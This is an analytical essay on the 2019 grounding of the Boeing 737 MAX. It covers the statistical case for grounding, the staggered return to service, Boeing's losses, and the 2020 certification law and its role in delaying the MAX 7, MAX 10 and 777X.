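Cranky Flier's blog post *In Defense of Not Grounding the 737 MAX*, written the day after the U.S. ban, argued for waiting. Nobody knew why Flight 302 had crashed. It had come down in the same phase of flight as the Lion Air jet, but some witnesses had described smoke and falling debris, which would suggest a different cause. Investigators would soon learn the cause from the flight recorders. The worldwide fleet was making about 25,000 flights a month, and the unions of pilots who flew the MAX at American, Southwest and United were all confident in it. The Southwest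 pilots alone had flown it more than 41,000 times.

The blog compared the MAX with the McDonnell Douglas DC-10, which the FAA grounded in June 1979 after an engine came off one at take-off in Chicago. The FAA acted because mechanics had found new cracks in the engine mountings of two other DC-10s, only 100 flight hours after the last inspection. On 11 March, the FAA had no similar physical evidence of danger in MAX jets that had not crashed.

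The pilots' confidence was worth less than it seemed. A rare sensor failure had to happen before MCAS became dangerous, so tens of thousands of uneventful flights said little about how crews would manage it. The promise of a quick answer from the recorders also cuts both ways. If the answer was only days away, grounding the aircraft until it came would have cost little. (Had the recorders cleared the MAX, the FAA could have lifted the ban within a week or two.)

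Arnold Barnett, an MIT statistician who studies aviation safety, called the FAA's reluctance to ground the MAX "arrogant and indefensible" in INFORMS's *The Boeing 737 MAX Crisis* (2019). He compared the MAX with two hypothetical extremes. If two aircraft of a new type crashed on its first day in service, nobody would ask for more data before grounding it. If thousands of aircraft had flown safely for many years and one then crashed mysteriously, grounding them all would be excessive. Barnett thought the MAX was much closer to the first case.

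Barnett also questioned why the FAA cared so much whether the crashes were linked, on the grounds that a different cause for the Ethiopian crash would have been worse, because fixing MCAS would not have removed the danger. This is true if the other cause was a second design fault, but it could have been a bomb or a crew error, and grounding the MAX would not have protected anyone from those.

### How unlikely two crashes were

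Barnett supported the argument by comparing death risks. Up to March 2019, the risk of being killed on a MAX flight was about 1 in 300,000. That was about 26 times the risk for air passengers worldwide between 2008 and 2017, which was 1 in 7.9 million.

These figures allow a simple test of whether the MAX might just have been unlucky. Both crashes killed everyone on board, so a risk of 1 in 300,000 corresponds to two total losses in about 600,000 flights. At the worldwide rate, that many flights would produce 600,000 ÷ 7,900,000 = 0.076 total losses on average. If crashes happen independently and at a constant rate, the chance of any particular number of them follows the Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counting rare events. The chance of two or more is then

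1 − e^(−0.076) × (1 + 0.076) ≈ 0.003, or about 0.3%.

The estimate of 600,000 flights is probably too high. The fleet was making about 8,600 flights a week when regulators grounded it. If weekly flights had risen steadily to that level since the first passenger flight in May 2017, the total would be nearer 400,000. The chance of two or more losses would then fall to about 0.1%, making bad luck an even poorer explanation.

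Other assumptions matter more. The worldwide rate averages very different airlines, and the MAX may have flown with riskier ones. If all 600,000 flights had carried five times the average risk for reasons unrelated to the aircraft, the chance of two or more losses would be about 6%, which is no longer negligible.

The test also singles out the MAX because it crashed. Among enough aircraft types, one will eventually have two early crashes by chance. If 20 new models each made 600,000 flights and crashed at the ordinary rate, the chance that at least one would have such a record is about 5%.

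Starting from the first crash avoids this problem. Regulators were already watching the MAX by November 2018, so they did not single it out because of the second crash, in March 2019. The fleet made very roughly 130,000 flights between the two crashes. At the worldwide rate of total losses per flight, the chance of another in that time was under 2%.

A coincidence with a 2% chance can still be the right explanation if the alternative is even less likely. The alternative here was a second MCAS crash, and the FAA had already estimated that risk. Its December figures imply about 0.012 expected MCAS crashes over the same period, compared with 0.017 expected losses from all ordinary causes combined. They assume, optimistically, that 99 crews in 100 would respond properly. Even so, and before anyone had looked at the flight path, there was roughly a 40% chance that MCAS had caused the second crash.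 The calculation is crude, but the FAA had more data than it acknowledged and could have done it on the afternoon of 10 March.

To infer from crashes that an aircraft model is unusually dangerous, regulators need a count of its flights and a known accident rate for comparison. Aviation has both, so regulators could suspect the 737 MAX after two crashes, before anyone understood the cause. Nobody has comparable figures for severe accidents involving AI models, so a government would find it harder to tell from the accident record alone whether one model was unusually dangerous.

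### The return to service

The FAA cleared the redesigned MAX on 18 November 2020. Its *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2020), sent out the same day, counted 72 of the jets on the American register and 390 worldwide, so the decision directly covered fewer than one in five. The FAA urged other countries to adopt its repair order and to treat its pilot training as a minimum, but each decided for itself.

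| Regulator | Cleared the aircraft | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 November 2020 | New software, rewiring, sensor tests and simulator training |
| Brazil | 25 November 2020 | The FAA's repair order |
| Canada | 18 January 2021, for flights from 20 January | A procedure for silencing a false stall warning, and its own training requirements |
| European Union | 27 January 2021 | The same stall-warning procedure, and a temporary ban on using the autopilot for certain high-precision approaches |
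| China | 2 December 2021, with passenger flights from 13 January 2023 | Its own repair order and pilot training |

Brazil, Canada and the EU had worked with the FAA on the new training, ending with joint trials at London's Gatwick Airport in September 2020. This helps explain why they let the aircraft fly again within about ten weeks of the FAA doing so.

The extra condition in Canada and the EU let pilots pull a circuit breaker to stop the stick shaker, a stall warning, once they were sure it was wrong. On the Lion Air flight that crashed, a false reading had kept the stick shaker on throughout.

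EASA also wanted a third source of angle-of-attack data, and Boeing agreed to develop one that would calculate the angle from other measurements. With two sensors, a computer can detect that they disagree but cannot tell which is wrong. Barnett had noted in the INFORMS article that Airbus generally uses three sensors and goes with the majority. EASA let the aircraft return to service with Boeing's two-sensor redesign and left the third source for later.

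China's regulator was the first major one to ground the MAX and the last to let it carry passengers again, almost four years later. It insisted that investigators clearly establish the causes of both crashes and that Boeing's changes address them. But Chinese airlines and officials also had less reason to hurry because of the pandemic and poor relations with the United States, so it is hard to say how much of the delay was due to safety concerns.

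Barnett had argued that the FAA should wait for its foreign counterparts before clearing the aircraft to fly again, because people would otherwise suspect another faulty risk analysis. The FAA went first anyway, and it more or less had to, because it was the regulator responsible for the design and the others were reviewing changes that needed its approval.

Many relatives of people killed on Flight 302 thought the aircraft was returned to service too soon. They objected that the FAA and Boeing had kept the technical documents behind the repair secret, so independent experts could not check the repair. Canadian families asked for an independent inquiry into why their regulator had accepted the aircraft and let it keep flying after the Lion Air crash.

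A month after the American ban ended, the Senate Commerce Committee gave some support to the families' distrust. It concluded that Boeing had "inappropriately influenced" FAA simulator tests during the recertification. The tests measured how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure, which Boeing and the FAA had previously misjudged. The finding casts limited doubt on the repair itself, because the new software is supposed to keep the aircraft controllable however slowly the crew responds. But it undermined the assurance families had been given that the FAA, not Boeing, was now in charge of the testing.

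## What the grounding stopped and what carried on

The bans kept 387 aircraft on the ground, about 1.6% of the world's passenger fleet. Boeing stopped delivering the 737 MAX and, for a few months, stopped building it, although the FAA had ordered neither. Boeing kept working on most of its planned aircraft. People flew more in 2019 than in 2018.

| Activity | Did the FAA forbid it? | What happened |
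|---|---|---|
| Use | Yes, apart from tests and some flights without passengers | Airlines had parked every MAX by 18 March 2019 |
| Sale | No | Boeing delivered none for about 21 months |
| Manufacture | No | Boeing slowed production in April 2019, stopped in January 2020 and restarted in May |
| Development of successors | No | Boeing kept working on three new models and shelved a fourth |

### How much flying stopped

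Before the bans, 59 airlines flew the MAX on about 8,600 flights a week. Counts of the fleet differ slightly. FlightGlobal's *More than a third of global 737 Max fleet grounded* put it at 385 delivered jets, 14 of them already in storage for other reasons.

The 1.6% share is the 387 grounded MAXs divided by a world fleet of roughly 24,000 aircraft, the figure in FlightAware's *Grounding the 737 Max Eases Turbulence for Airlines*. About a third of that fleet were 737s, so for every grounded MAX, about 20 older 737s could keep flying. The estimated effect on fuel use was similar in scale: analysts at S&P Global Platts thought the grounding might cut world jet fuel demand by up to 1.3%, according to Hellenic Shipping News' *Global jet fuel demand likely to slip 1.3%*.

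The effect grew because airlines had been counting on new MAX jets that did not arrive. In February 2019 they had scheduled 62.7 million seats on the MAX for that summer. By August they had removed 41 million of them, according to data from the flight analysts OAG reported in TTG's *Boeing 737 Max grounding drains summer seat capacity*.

Airlines replaced the grounded MAXs mostly with older aircraft, extending leases, putting off maintenance and buying second-hand jets. United, for example, bought 19 used 737-700s. The monthly rent for a ten-year-old 737 NG rose from about $230,000 in January 2019 to $300,000 in September. The airlines that had bought the most MAX jets suffered most. Southwest, which had 34, estimated the damage at $435 million for the first nine months of 2019, and American was cancelling 115 flights a day.

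The grounding hardly hurt the world's airlines as a whole. Passenger traffic, measured by the distance people flew, rose by 4.2% in 2019, according to the airlines' trade association, IATA (2020). Growth had been 7.3% in 2018, but IATA blamed the slowdown mainly on a weaker economy, poor trade and political tensions. The grounding had a clearer effect on the supply of seats. IATA's *Heading towards a capacity challenge* (2019) named it as one reason capacity was growing by only 3–4% a year, down from 6–7%.

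Traffic grew faster than capacity in 2019, so airlines filled a record 82.6% of their seats. Some airlines may even have benefited from the grounding, since they had been adding more seats than they could easily sell. According to the column carried by FlightAware and BloombergQuint, fares had been falling and the grounding had tightened the market.

Older 737s also had faults during this time. In 2019 Boeing found cracks in a part that helps join the 737 NG's wings to its fuselage. The FAA ordered inspections of certain NGs but did not ground the whole generation.

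### Why Boeing stopped deliveries and production

Boeing first expected a short interruption. In April 2019 it cut production from 52 aircraft a month to 42 and stored the finished jets. By 16 December it had about 400 in storage, and Boeing (2019) announced that it would suspend production from January. It said that approval of the repair had slipped into 2020 and that it wanted to deliver the stored jets first. Nine months of production at 42 a month is 378 aircraft, so almost everything built since the slowdown must have gone into storage.

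The ban on flying did stop production, but only after nine months. During that time Boeing paid to build jets it could not deliver, and manufacturers collect much of an aircraft's price on delivery. Boeing's total debt roughly doubled in 2019, from $13.8 billion to $27.3 billion. A company with less money or fewer other products would have had to stop sooner.

In November 2019 Boeing still hoped to resume MAX deliveries that December and expected the jets to carry passengers a month later. It delivered the first 27 in December 2020, according to the Anchorage Daily News article *Boeing production plummeted in 2020* (2021). Boeing reported about 425 still in storage in its 2020 annual report, so before deliveries resumed it had about 450 finished MAX jets in storage, more than airlines had owned when the ban began.

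The factory restarted in May 2020 and built aircraft slowly for the rest of the year. The length of the stoppage is harder to interpret because Boeing also closed its Seattle-area plants for several weeks that spring to protect workers from COVID-19.

The grounding put no pressure on Airbus, whose A320neo is the MAX's main competitor. Airbus delivered a record 863 aircraft in 2019, while Boeing delivered 380, AVweb reported. The Saudi airline flyadeal suspended a deal for 30 MAX jets and planned to switch to the A320neo. In January 2020 General Electric, which makes engines for both aircraft in a joint venture with the French company Safran, shifted some of the production capacity that the MAX no longer needed to engines for the A320neo.

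Some customers kept ordering the MAX, evidently expecting the repair to work. Boeing took orders for 30 of the aircraft at the Dubai Air Show in November 2019, eight months into the ban.

### What happened to Boeing's next aircraft

Boeing was developing three new models when the grounding began, and it continued with all of them. Two were versions of the MAX, the smaller MAX 7 and the larger MAX 10. The third was the 777X, a long-distance aircraft with new wings and engines. It first flew on 25 January 2020, while the MAX was still grounded and its production was suspended.

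The 777X then fell well behind schedule. In January 2020, Boeing (2020) was aiming for a first delivery in 2021. A year later, Boeing (2021) expected it in late 2023 and recorded a $6.5 billion charge on the programme. Its reasons included lower demand because of the pandemic, talks with customers about when they wanted their aircraft, and a new assessment of what regulators would require, which had led Boeing to modify the design.

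That last reason links the delay to the MAX, because Boeing's annual report acknowledged that regulators around the world were examining all new aircraft more closely after the two crashes. The grounding order did not apply to the 777X, but the accidents made the 777X harder to certify. The report doesn't separate this effect from the pandemic's, so it is impossible to tell how much of the two-year delay came from each. At the end of 2020, Boeing planned to deliver the first MAX 7 in 2021 and the first MAX 10 in 2023. It missed both dates, and changes to certification law after the crashes were part of the context.

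The grounding most seriously affected an aircraft that Boeing had not yet formally launched, the New Midsize Airplane (NMA), which would have carried roughly 220 to 270 passengers and entered service in 2025. Boeing was about to ask its board, in March or April 2019, for permission to offer the NMA to airlines, but the second crash derailed the plan, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Heads Back to Drawing Board on NMA*. Boeing postponed the decision while it dealt with the MAX. In January 2020 its new chief executive, Dave Calhoun, ordered a fresh start, which in effect shelved plans worth $15–20 billion, as Arab News' *Boeing’s new CEO orders rethink on key jetliner project* reported.

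Calhoun attributed the decision mainly to competition and said it was "not so much MAX related". Competition did play a part. In June 2019 Airbus had launched the A321XLR, a long-range aircraft that would compete with the NMA, and both American and United had chosen it. But the grounding was part of the reason Boeing had nothing to offer those airlines when Airbus won them.

The NMA might still have failed without the crashes. Boeing had been working on it in earnest since 2015 without launching it. Rolls-Royce withdrew from the competition to supply its engines in February 2019, before the second crash, because it doubted it could meet Boeing's schedule. Boeing probably lost its best chance to launch the aircraft because of the grounding, but nobody can know whether the board would have approved it or whether it would have sold.

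Boeing lost time and a product, but much of the work survived. Calhoun folded the NMA and a possible replacement for the 737 into one search for Boeing's next design, according to The Air Current's *Boeing collapses NMA and FSA into a single search*. Senior people at Boeing told Aviation Week that a 737 replacement could use the materials, systems and production methods developed for the NMA.

Boeing's total research spending also held up fairly well until the pandemic, falling by less than 2% in 2019, to $3.2 billion. Its airliner division cut research spending by 11% that year, mostly on the 777X and the MAX, and by another 29% in 2020.

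### What the grounding cost Boeing

The figures for 2019 are the best guide to what the grounding did by itself. Later figures make it easy to overstate the damage, because the pandemic arrived a year into the ban and did far more harm to aviation. By late 2020, IATA expected passenger traffic for the year to be more than 60% below its 2019 level.

| Boeing's results | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
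| 737s delivered | 580 | 127 | 43 |
| Other airliners delivered | 226 | 253 | 114 |
| Revenue | $101.1 billion | $76.6 billion | $58.2 billion |
| Net profit or loss | $10.5 billion profit | $0.6 billion loss | $11.9 billion loss |
| Research spending on airliners | $2.2 billion | $2.0 billion | $1.4 billion |

Deliveries of Boeing's other airliners rose by 12% in 2019, even as 737 deliveries collapsed. The grounding wiped out the company's profit but did not stop it from building and selling its other airliners. Deliveries of those airliners fell by more than half in 2020 because of the pandemic and separate production faults on the 787.

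By late January 2020 Boeing had put the cost of the grounding at $18.6 billion, according to FreightWaves' *MAX grounding pushes Boeing to $1 billion fourth-quarter loss*. About $8.3 billion of this was to compensate airlines, $6.3 billion was for higher production costs, and $4 billion was what Boeing expected to lose from stopping the factory and restarting it slowly. By November 2020 banks estimated the direct cost at about $20 billion. Boeing had already counted most of that before the pandemic had much effect on its business.

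The much larger loss of 2020 had several causes. Boeing lost $12.8 billion on its operations that year. The charges it tied directly to the MAX add up to about $4.2 billion, or a third of that:

- $2.6 billion in abnormal production costs
- $0.5 billion in further compensation for airlines
- $0.4 billion for storage, pilot training, software and similar expenses
- $0.7 billion from a settlement with the US Department of Justice, which had charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States in connection with the FAA's evaluation of the MAX

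The charge on the 777X was larger than all of these together. The $4.2 billion is also an underestimate of what the grounding cost in 2020, because it leaves out the profit on jets Boeing could otherwise have delivered, at least before airlines stopped wanting them.

Cancelled orders are harder to divide between the grounding and the pandemic. Banks put Boeing's indirect losses at more than $60 billion, for about 1,200 lost sales. That figure is the value of the sales, not the profit on them, and Boeing could hope to win some back at lower prices. Cumulative firm orders for the 737, including aircraft already delivered, fell by 183 in 2019 and by 1,073 in 2020, so about 85% of the loss came in the year of the pandemic.

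The pandemic was only partly to blame for the 85%, though. Contracts often let a customer reject an aircraft that arrives much later than promised, and the grounding had made hundreds of aircraft late. Many airlines that no longer needed new jets in 2020 could get out of their contracts only because of the grounding. Without it, Boeing would probably have had to grant more postponements but lost fewer orders.

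### Other flight software and predictions about AI

Regulators did not restrict flight software in general. Many modern airliners are fly-by-wire, meaning the pilot's controls send signals to computers, which move the surfaces that steer the aircraft. Airbus's software keeps its aircraft within set limits of speed and attitude, whatever the pilot does. Boeing's 777 and 787 are also fly-by-wire but let the pilot override the limits. These systems play a much larger part in ordinary flying than MCAS did, and the aircraft that depend on them stayed in service.

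Boeing even considered relying more on software. Calhoun said in January 2020 that the company had always favoured aircraft that needed more flying by the pilot than its competitor's, and that Boeing and the FAA might have to settle this question before designing the next aircraft. Aviation Week took this as a sign that Boeing could move closer to Airbus's approach. That would be a reasonable response to the crashes, because a well-designed system with more authority than MCAS could still be safer.

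Some commentators in March 2019 expected the damage to spread to artificial intelligence. Alessandro Bruno, an aerospace analyst, said the Ethiopian crash showed the limits of AI and should convince Tesla to slow its work on self-driving cars, according to eTurboNews' *Boeing 737 MAX’s disasters could impair global Artificial Intelligence development*. The article also cited unnamed finance experts who thought the scandal might cause deep concern about the whole AI sector's credibility.

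AI development did not slow down while the MAX was grounded. OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a language model far larger than its predecessor, in the middle of 2020, and Tesla began testing more capable self-driving software with selected customers that October. The prediction that AI development would slow rested on a loose comparison, because MCAS was a short set of fixed, hand-written rules, whereas GPT-3 had learned from enormous amounts of text. AI developers could find nothing in common between their own systems and what had gone wrong in the MAX, except that both were software.

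## How certification changed and which later aircraft it slowed

The FAA approved the 737 MAX in March 2017 without fully understanding MCAS. In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which changed how the agency approves new airliners. Boeing's next three models all ran years late. The FAA certified the MAX 7 on 3 August 2026 and the MAX 10 on 20 October 2026, but had still not certified the 777X by late November.

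The Act caused some of this delay. The rest came from faults that Boeing and its suppliers would have had to fix anyway, although regulators had also become less willing to approve an aircraft with a known fault.

### How the FAA came to approve MCAS

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure counted the MAX as the 12th derivative of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967. When a manufacturer changes an approved design, the significantly changed parts generally have to meet current standards, but the FAA can judge the rest by older ones. The FAA can also grant exceptions, and in 2014 Boeing obtained some from the modern rules on crew alerting, which cover how an aircraft alerts its pilots to failures and indicates their urgency. The MAX therefore kept much the same warnings as earlier 737s and lacked the central display of faults found on Boeing's other jets.

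Approving an aircraft as a variant encourages regulators to look at changes one at a time. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, reported in October 2019 that Boeing's certification documents had never presented MCAS as one complete function. The details were scattered, so it was hard to work out what the system could do to the aircraft. The panel thought FAA specialists would probably have examined MCAS more closely if they had known how it used the stabiliser.

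Boeing had a reason to keep MCAS inconspicuous. According to the record of a 2013 meeting, presenting it as a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". In 2016, Boeing quadrupled how far MCAS could move the stabilizer at low speed. Some FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided on pilot training told the Transportation Department's inspector general that they had not known.

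Boeing's own employees did much of the checking. Under a practice called **delegation**, the FAA lets a manufacturer's staff carry out certification work on its behalf because it has too few people to do it all. Boeing had about 1,500 employees in this role, and a few dozen FAA staff oversaw them. Boeing wanted the aircraft approved quickly, and in the company's 2016 survey, 39% of respondents reported undue pressure.

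The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed "grossly insufficient oversight" and regulatory capture, meaning that the FAA had come to serve the company it was supposed to regulate. But delegation can't be the whole explanation, because the committee also found that the MAX's chief project engineer, Michael Teal, had approved MCAS without fully understanding it. A larger team of FAA engineers reading the same scattered documents might have missed the danger too.

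Boeing and the FAA suggested in their defence that the certification had complied with the rules. The committee replied that if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months, the rules needed repair. The defence is also weaker than it sounds, because it relies on Boeing's assumption about how well pilots would cope, which the FAA had accepted without testing it properly.

### The criminal case

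Boeing admitted in January 2021 that two of its technical pilots had deceived FAA officials about MCAS. Those officials were responsible for pilot training. Boeing agreed to pay just over $2.5 billion, and prosecutors agreed to drop the fraud charge if it kept to the terms for three years. About 70% of the payment, $1.77 billion, went to airlines, $500 million went to the families of the people killed, and $243.6 million was a criminal fine.

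Prosecutors decided in May 2024 that Boeing had broken the agreement by doing too little to prevent further fraud. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the terms. The Justice Department replaced the plea deal with a settlement worth about $1.1 billion that let Boeing avoid a conviction, and the judge dismissed the case in November 2025 despite objections from many families. In 2022, a jury had acquitted Mark Forkner, one of the two pilots and the only person prosecutors charged.

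### What Congress required

The Act became law on 27 December 2020, less than six weeks after the American ban ended. Several of its provisions appear to address what had gone wrong with MCAS.

The disclosure rule covers any system that can operate a safety-critical control, or change an aircraft's flight path or speed, without a command from the crew. The manufacturer must tell the FAA what the system is for, how it works and how it can fail. It must also report later changes to the system, the kind of information that did not reach key FAA staff in 2016.

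Another provision, the U.S. Code's *Pilot training requirements*, bars the FAA from certifying a new airliner or variant unless the manufacturer has used "realistic assumptions" about how quickly pilots respond, backed by test data, analysis or other technical evidence. For the MAX, Boeing had assumed much faster reactions than one of its own test pilots managed in the simulator. The ban takes effect only once the FAA has issued regulations, so its force depends on how quickly and strictly the agency writes them.

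The same law is meant to keep sales promises from shaping pilot training. Boeing had offered Southwest a rebate of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training, which gave Boeing's managers a strong motive to avoid that requirement. The FAA must now review a manufacturer's training proposals independently. Until the FAA sets the requirements, the manufacturer may not offer buyers financial incentives linked to training, and any assurance it gives them must carry a clear disclaimer.

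Congress kept delegation but limited it. The FAA must check the assumptions about how people will behave before it can let a manufacturer's staff decide that a critical design feature complies or review the feature's safety assessment. The FAA also approves the individual employees who act on its behalf. Supervisors may not interfere with these employees. Under the U.S. Code, interference includes threats, harassment and assigning conflicting duties.

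The Act still let manufacturers build on old designs. It required the FAA to work with other countries on the rules for variants, but the MAX 7 and the MAX 10 both received amended type certificates, as the first MAX had. Designing them from scratch would have made each aircraft far more expensive, and not safer in every respect, because a new design lacks the decades of service that reveal faults in an old one.

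### The crew-alerting deadline

One provision nearly led to the cancellation of two aircraft. It barred the FAA, from 27 December 2022, from certifying any airliner unless its alerting system distinguished between warnings, cautions and advisories and helped the crew decide what to deal with first. The 737 had no such system, and by mid-2022 the MAX 10 looked likely to miss the deadline. That July, Dave Calhoun, then Boeing's chief executive, said the company might cancel the MAX 10 if Congress did not extend the deadline.

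Boeing argued that pilots who switch between versions of the MAX are safer if every cockpit works the same way. Relatives of the crash victims opposed an exemption. Their distrust was understandable, because Boeing had also cited the similarity between old and new 737s to justify telling pilots so little about MCAS.

Congress gave way in December 2022, and the exemption became law on 29 December, two days after the deadline. It applied to any aircraft whose manufacturer had sought approval before 27 December 2020, which covered both the MAX 7 and the MAX 10. In exchange, every MAX would have to get two improvements that Boeing was developing for the MAX 10:

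- A "synthetic" angle-of-attack system, the third source of data that European regulators had asked for.
- A switch for silencing false stall and overspeed warnings, in place of the circuit breaker that Canada and the EU let pilots pull.

Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) explains that pilots who encounter an angle-of-attack problem currently have to work through a long checklist, which the new system greatly simplifies. Boeing must pay for the changes across the fleet. Many in the industry had expected these upgrades anyway, according to Aviation Week's *New Federal Law Mandates Safety System Upgrades For 737 MAX*.

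The deadlines are counted from the approval of the MAX 10. From 20 October 2027, the FAA may not issue a first airworthiness certificate to a new MAX without the improvements. From 20 October 2029, nobody may operate a MAX that lacks them. Congress has in effect scheduled two more halts for the MAX, which Boeing and the airlines can avoid by making the improvements in time. The second could affect far more jets than the 2019 grounding did, because Boeing had delivered nearly 2,500 by the end of September 2026, more than six times the number that regulators grounded.

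The FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) set out plans to certify the changes for the other MAX models, make sure Boeing gave airlines instructions in time, and check that airlines modified their US-registered jets.

The exemption was probably a reasonable compromise. The original rule would have produced a better alerting system on two new versions of the MAX but changed nothing on the jets already carrying passengers. The exemption brought smaller improvements to every MAX. Its weakness is that every month of delay to the MAX 10 also postponed the deadline for the rest of the fleet. An airline could legally still be flying a MAX without the third data source almost nine years after the FAA lifted the grounding. If Boeing had cancelled the MAX 10, the deadlines would never have taken effect.

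In a press release reproduced in ATC News' *U.S. FAA certifies Boeing 737-10, largest member of 737 MAX family* (2026), Boeing describes the MAX 10 as the first commercial aircraft certified "to the full extent" of the Act. The claim refers to the Act's requirements for safety assessments and human factors, the study of how people use equipment and make mistakes with it. Because of the exemption, the MAX 10 did not have to meet the Act's general standard for crew alerting.

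### How late the MAX 7 and MAX 10 were

Boeing's plans from the start of 2021 are a useful baseline because by then the grounding was over, the pandemic had already upset the earlier schedules, and the Act had just become law.

| Aircraft | First delivery, as planned before the crashes | First delivery, as planned at the start of 2021 | What happened | Minimum delay since the 2021 plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
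| MAX 7 | 2019 | 2021 | Certified 3 August 2026 | 4 years 7 months |
| MAX 10 | 2020 | 2023 | Certified 20 October 2026 | 2 years 9 months |
| 777X | 2020 | Late 2023 | Not yet certified, with delivery in 2027 at the earliest | 3 years |

The minimum delays run from the end of the planned year to certification or, for the 777X, to the start of 2027. They are slightly too short for the two MAX versions, because the first delivery to an airline comes after certification.

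The time from first flight to certification also shows the delay, without relying on Boeing's forecasts, which may have been too optimistic. The first MAX flew in January 2016, and the FAA certified it a little over 13 months later. The MAX 7, a smaller version of the same aircraft, first flew on 16 March 2018 and waited more than eight years and four months for certification, over seven times as long.

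A fault in the engine anti-ice system caused much of the MAX 7's delay. The system could overheat the engine inlet and weaken the structure around it. AirInsight's *FAA certifies Boeing 737 MAX 7; Crucial for Boeing* calls this the long-standing holdup. MAX jets already in service had the same fault, but in August 2023 the FAA let them keep flying and told pilots not to run the system for more than five minutes in dry air.

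Boeing asked the FAA that December for a temporary exemption, so that the agency could certify the MAX 7 before Boeing redesigned the system. It withdrew the request in January 2024, after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight. Boeing evidently thought by then that little else stood in the way of approval. If so, the anti-ice fault accounts for about two and a half years of the delay since the 2021 plan. The other two years or so came from the new certification process, the pandemic and Boeing's slow progress with its safety assessments.

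This division probably understates the effect of the crashes. The anti-ice fault was an engineering problem, but it held up the MAX 7 for so long only because Boeing could no longer expect to get an aircraft approved before fixing it. Before 2018 the FAA might well have granted the exemption, because pilots were already coping with the fault on other MAX jets and the agency used to accept that kind of argument more readily.

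The FAA (2026) also required changes to the MAX 7's flight-control software and crew alerting, partly because of the Act. It performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and human factors. ABC News' *FAA certifies Boeing's new 737 Max 7 jetliner for flight* (2026) attributed the delay to technical issues and closer scrutiny after the crashes.

The MAX 10 needed the anti-ice redesign as well as the new angle-of-attack system. Its test programme included nearly 1,000 flights (Ryan, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, 2026). The delay most clearly due to the Act came at the end. In July 2026 Boeing had finished the certification flights but still had to complete several safety assessments and reviews of how it had developed the aircraft's systems (Boeing, *737-10 completes final certification flight*, 2026). The FAA approved the aircraft about three months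 later. The Act's effect was surely larger than those three months, because Boeing had been preparing the assessments and reviews for years alongside the flight tests.

While it waited, Boeing kept building aircraft it could not deliver, as it had during the grounding. In June 2026 it had 25 finished MAX 7s with a median age of 1,222 days (more than three years). AirInsight valued them at about $1.4 billion and estimated that financing and storing the undelivered MAX 7s and MAX 10s cost Boeing about $99 million a year.

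### Where the 777X stands

The 777X has a different cockpit, wing and engines from the MAX, and no MCAS fault to repair. Its delays therefore show that the crashes had consequences for aircraft other than the 737.

| When Boeing changed the schedule | New date for first delivery | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| By January 2020 | 2021, instead of 2020 | Trouble with the new GE9X engine |
| January 2021 | Late 2023 | The pandemic, talks with customers and stricter regulators |
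| April 2022 | 2025 | More time needed for certification |
| October 2024 | 2026 | A pause in flight tests, other development problems and a strike |
| October 2025 | 2027 | Slow progress through certification |

Boeing paused 777X flight tests in August 2024 after finding damage to a thrust link, a part that helps attach the engine to the wing. Flights resumed in January 2025, Avionews reported. Kelly Ortberg, Boeing's chief executive, attributed the further delay announced in October 2025 to the certification process and not to any newly discovered fault, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Boeing pushes 777X jet deliveries to 2027 amid certification delays* (2025). AVweb's *Boeing Pushes 777X to 2027, Takes $4.9 Billion Charge* reported that the FAA had been slower to authorise flight tests than Boeing expected.

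These authorisations matter because the FAA now releases the 777X's certification tests in stages. It approved the second-to-last stage in early June 2026. The final stage covers a few systems with their finished software, according to Aviation Week. Long flights over remote areas and general reliability tests still had to follow.

If Boeing's explanations are right, certification accounts for roughly two and a half years of the seven-year delay to 2027, and engineering faults and the strike account for about two. The remaining two and a half years come from the January 2021 change to the date, which was due to both the pandemic and stricter regulation.

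A regulator may withhold an authorisation because it is slow or because the manufacturer has not supplied what it needs, and Boeing has an obvious interest in blaming the certification process. In May 2021 the FAA told Boeing that the 777X was not ready for certification flights. Its reasons included incomplete data from Boeing and an incident the previous December, hard to ignore after MCAS, in which a test aircraft had pitched without a command from its pilots.

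More delay to the 777X now seems likely. In September 2026 Ortberg announced that the schedule would slip again because the engine was still awaiting approval (*Boeing meldet neue Verzögerungen bei der 777X*). One of the engine's seals had proved less durable than intended, though GE Aerospace, which makes the engine, was confident this would not prevent the aircraft from entering service in 2027 (KSL, *GE Aerospace confident GE9X mid-seal issue will not delay Boeing 777X*). On 27 October Ortberg said that Boeing still lacked the FAA's authorisation to complete the certification flights (Eastmoney, *波音首席执行官表示：仍未获得美国联邦航空管理局（FAA）授权完成777X飞行测试认证*, 2026). In November, Aviation Week's *Where Is The Boeing 777X?* described certification as heading for another delay.

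Slower approval has been expensive. Boeing recorded a charge of $6.5 billion for the 777X delay of January 2021 and another of $4.9 billion for the one in October 2025. The two charges total more than half of what banks estimated the MAX grounding had cost Boeing directly, although the pandemic caused part of the first charge.

### Who certifies each new jet

The FAA also took back some work it had delegated to Boeing. Boeing's staff used to issue airworthiness certificates for its new jets on the agency's behalf. The FAA stopped this for the MAX in 2019, after the crashes, and for the 787 in 2022, because of production faults.

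The FAA returned the authority gradually. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some MAX and 787 jets on alternating weeks, as the FAA (2025) had announced. The FAA (2026) then let Boeing issue certificates for all new jets of both types from 20 July 2026, explaining that its findings on production quality over eight months had been comparable whether Boeing or the FAA issued them. The agency had withheld full authority for the MAX for more than six and a half years, roughly four times as long as the grounding.

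Alternating weeks was a sensible way to test Boeing. If its staff had been approving jets that the FAA would have rejected, results should have differed between the two sets of weeks. But Boeing's staff knew they were being tested, and extra FAA inspectors were watching the production line. The agency's announcement also gave no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how large a difference the comparison could have detected.

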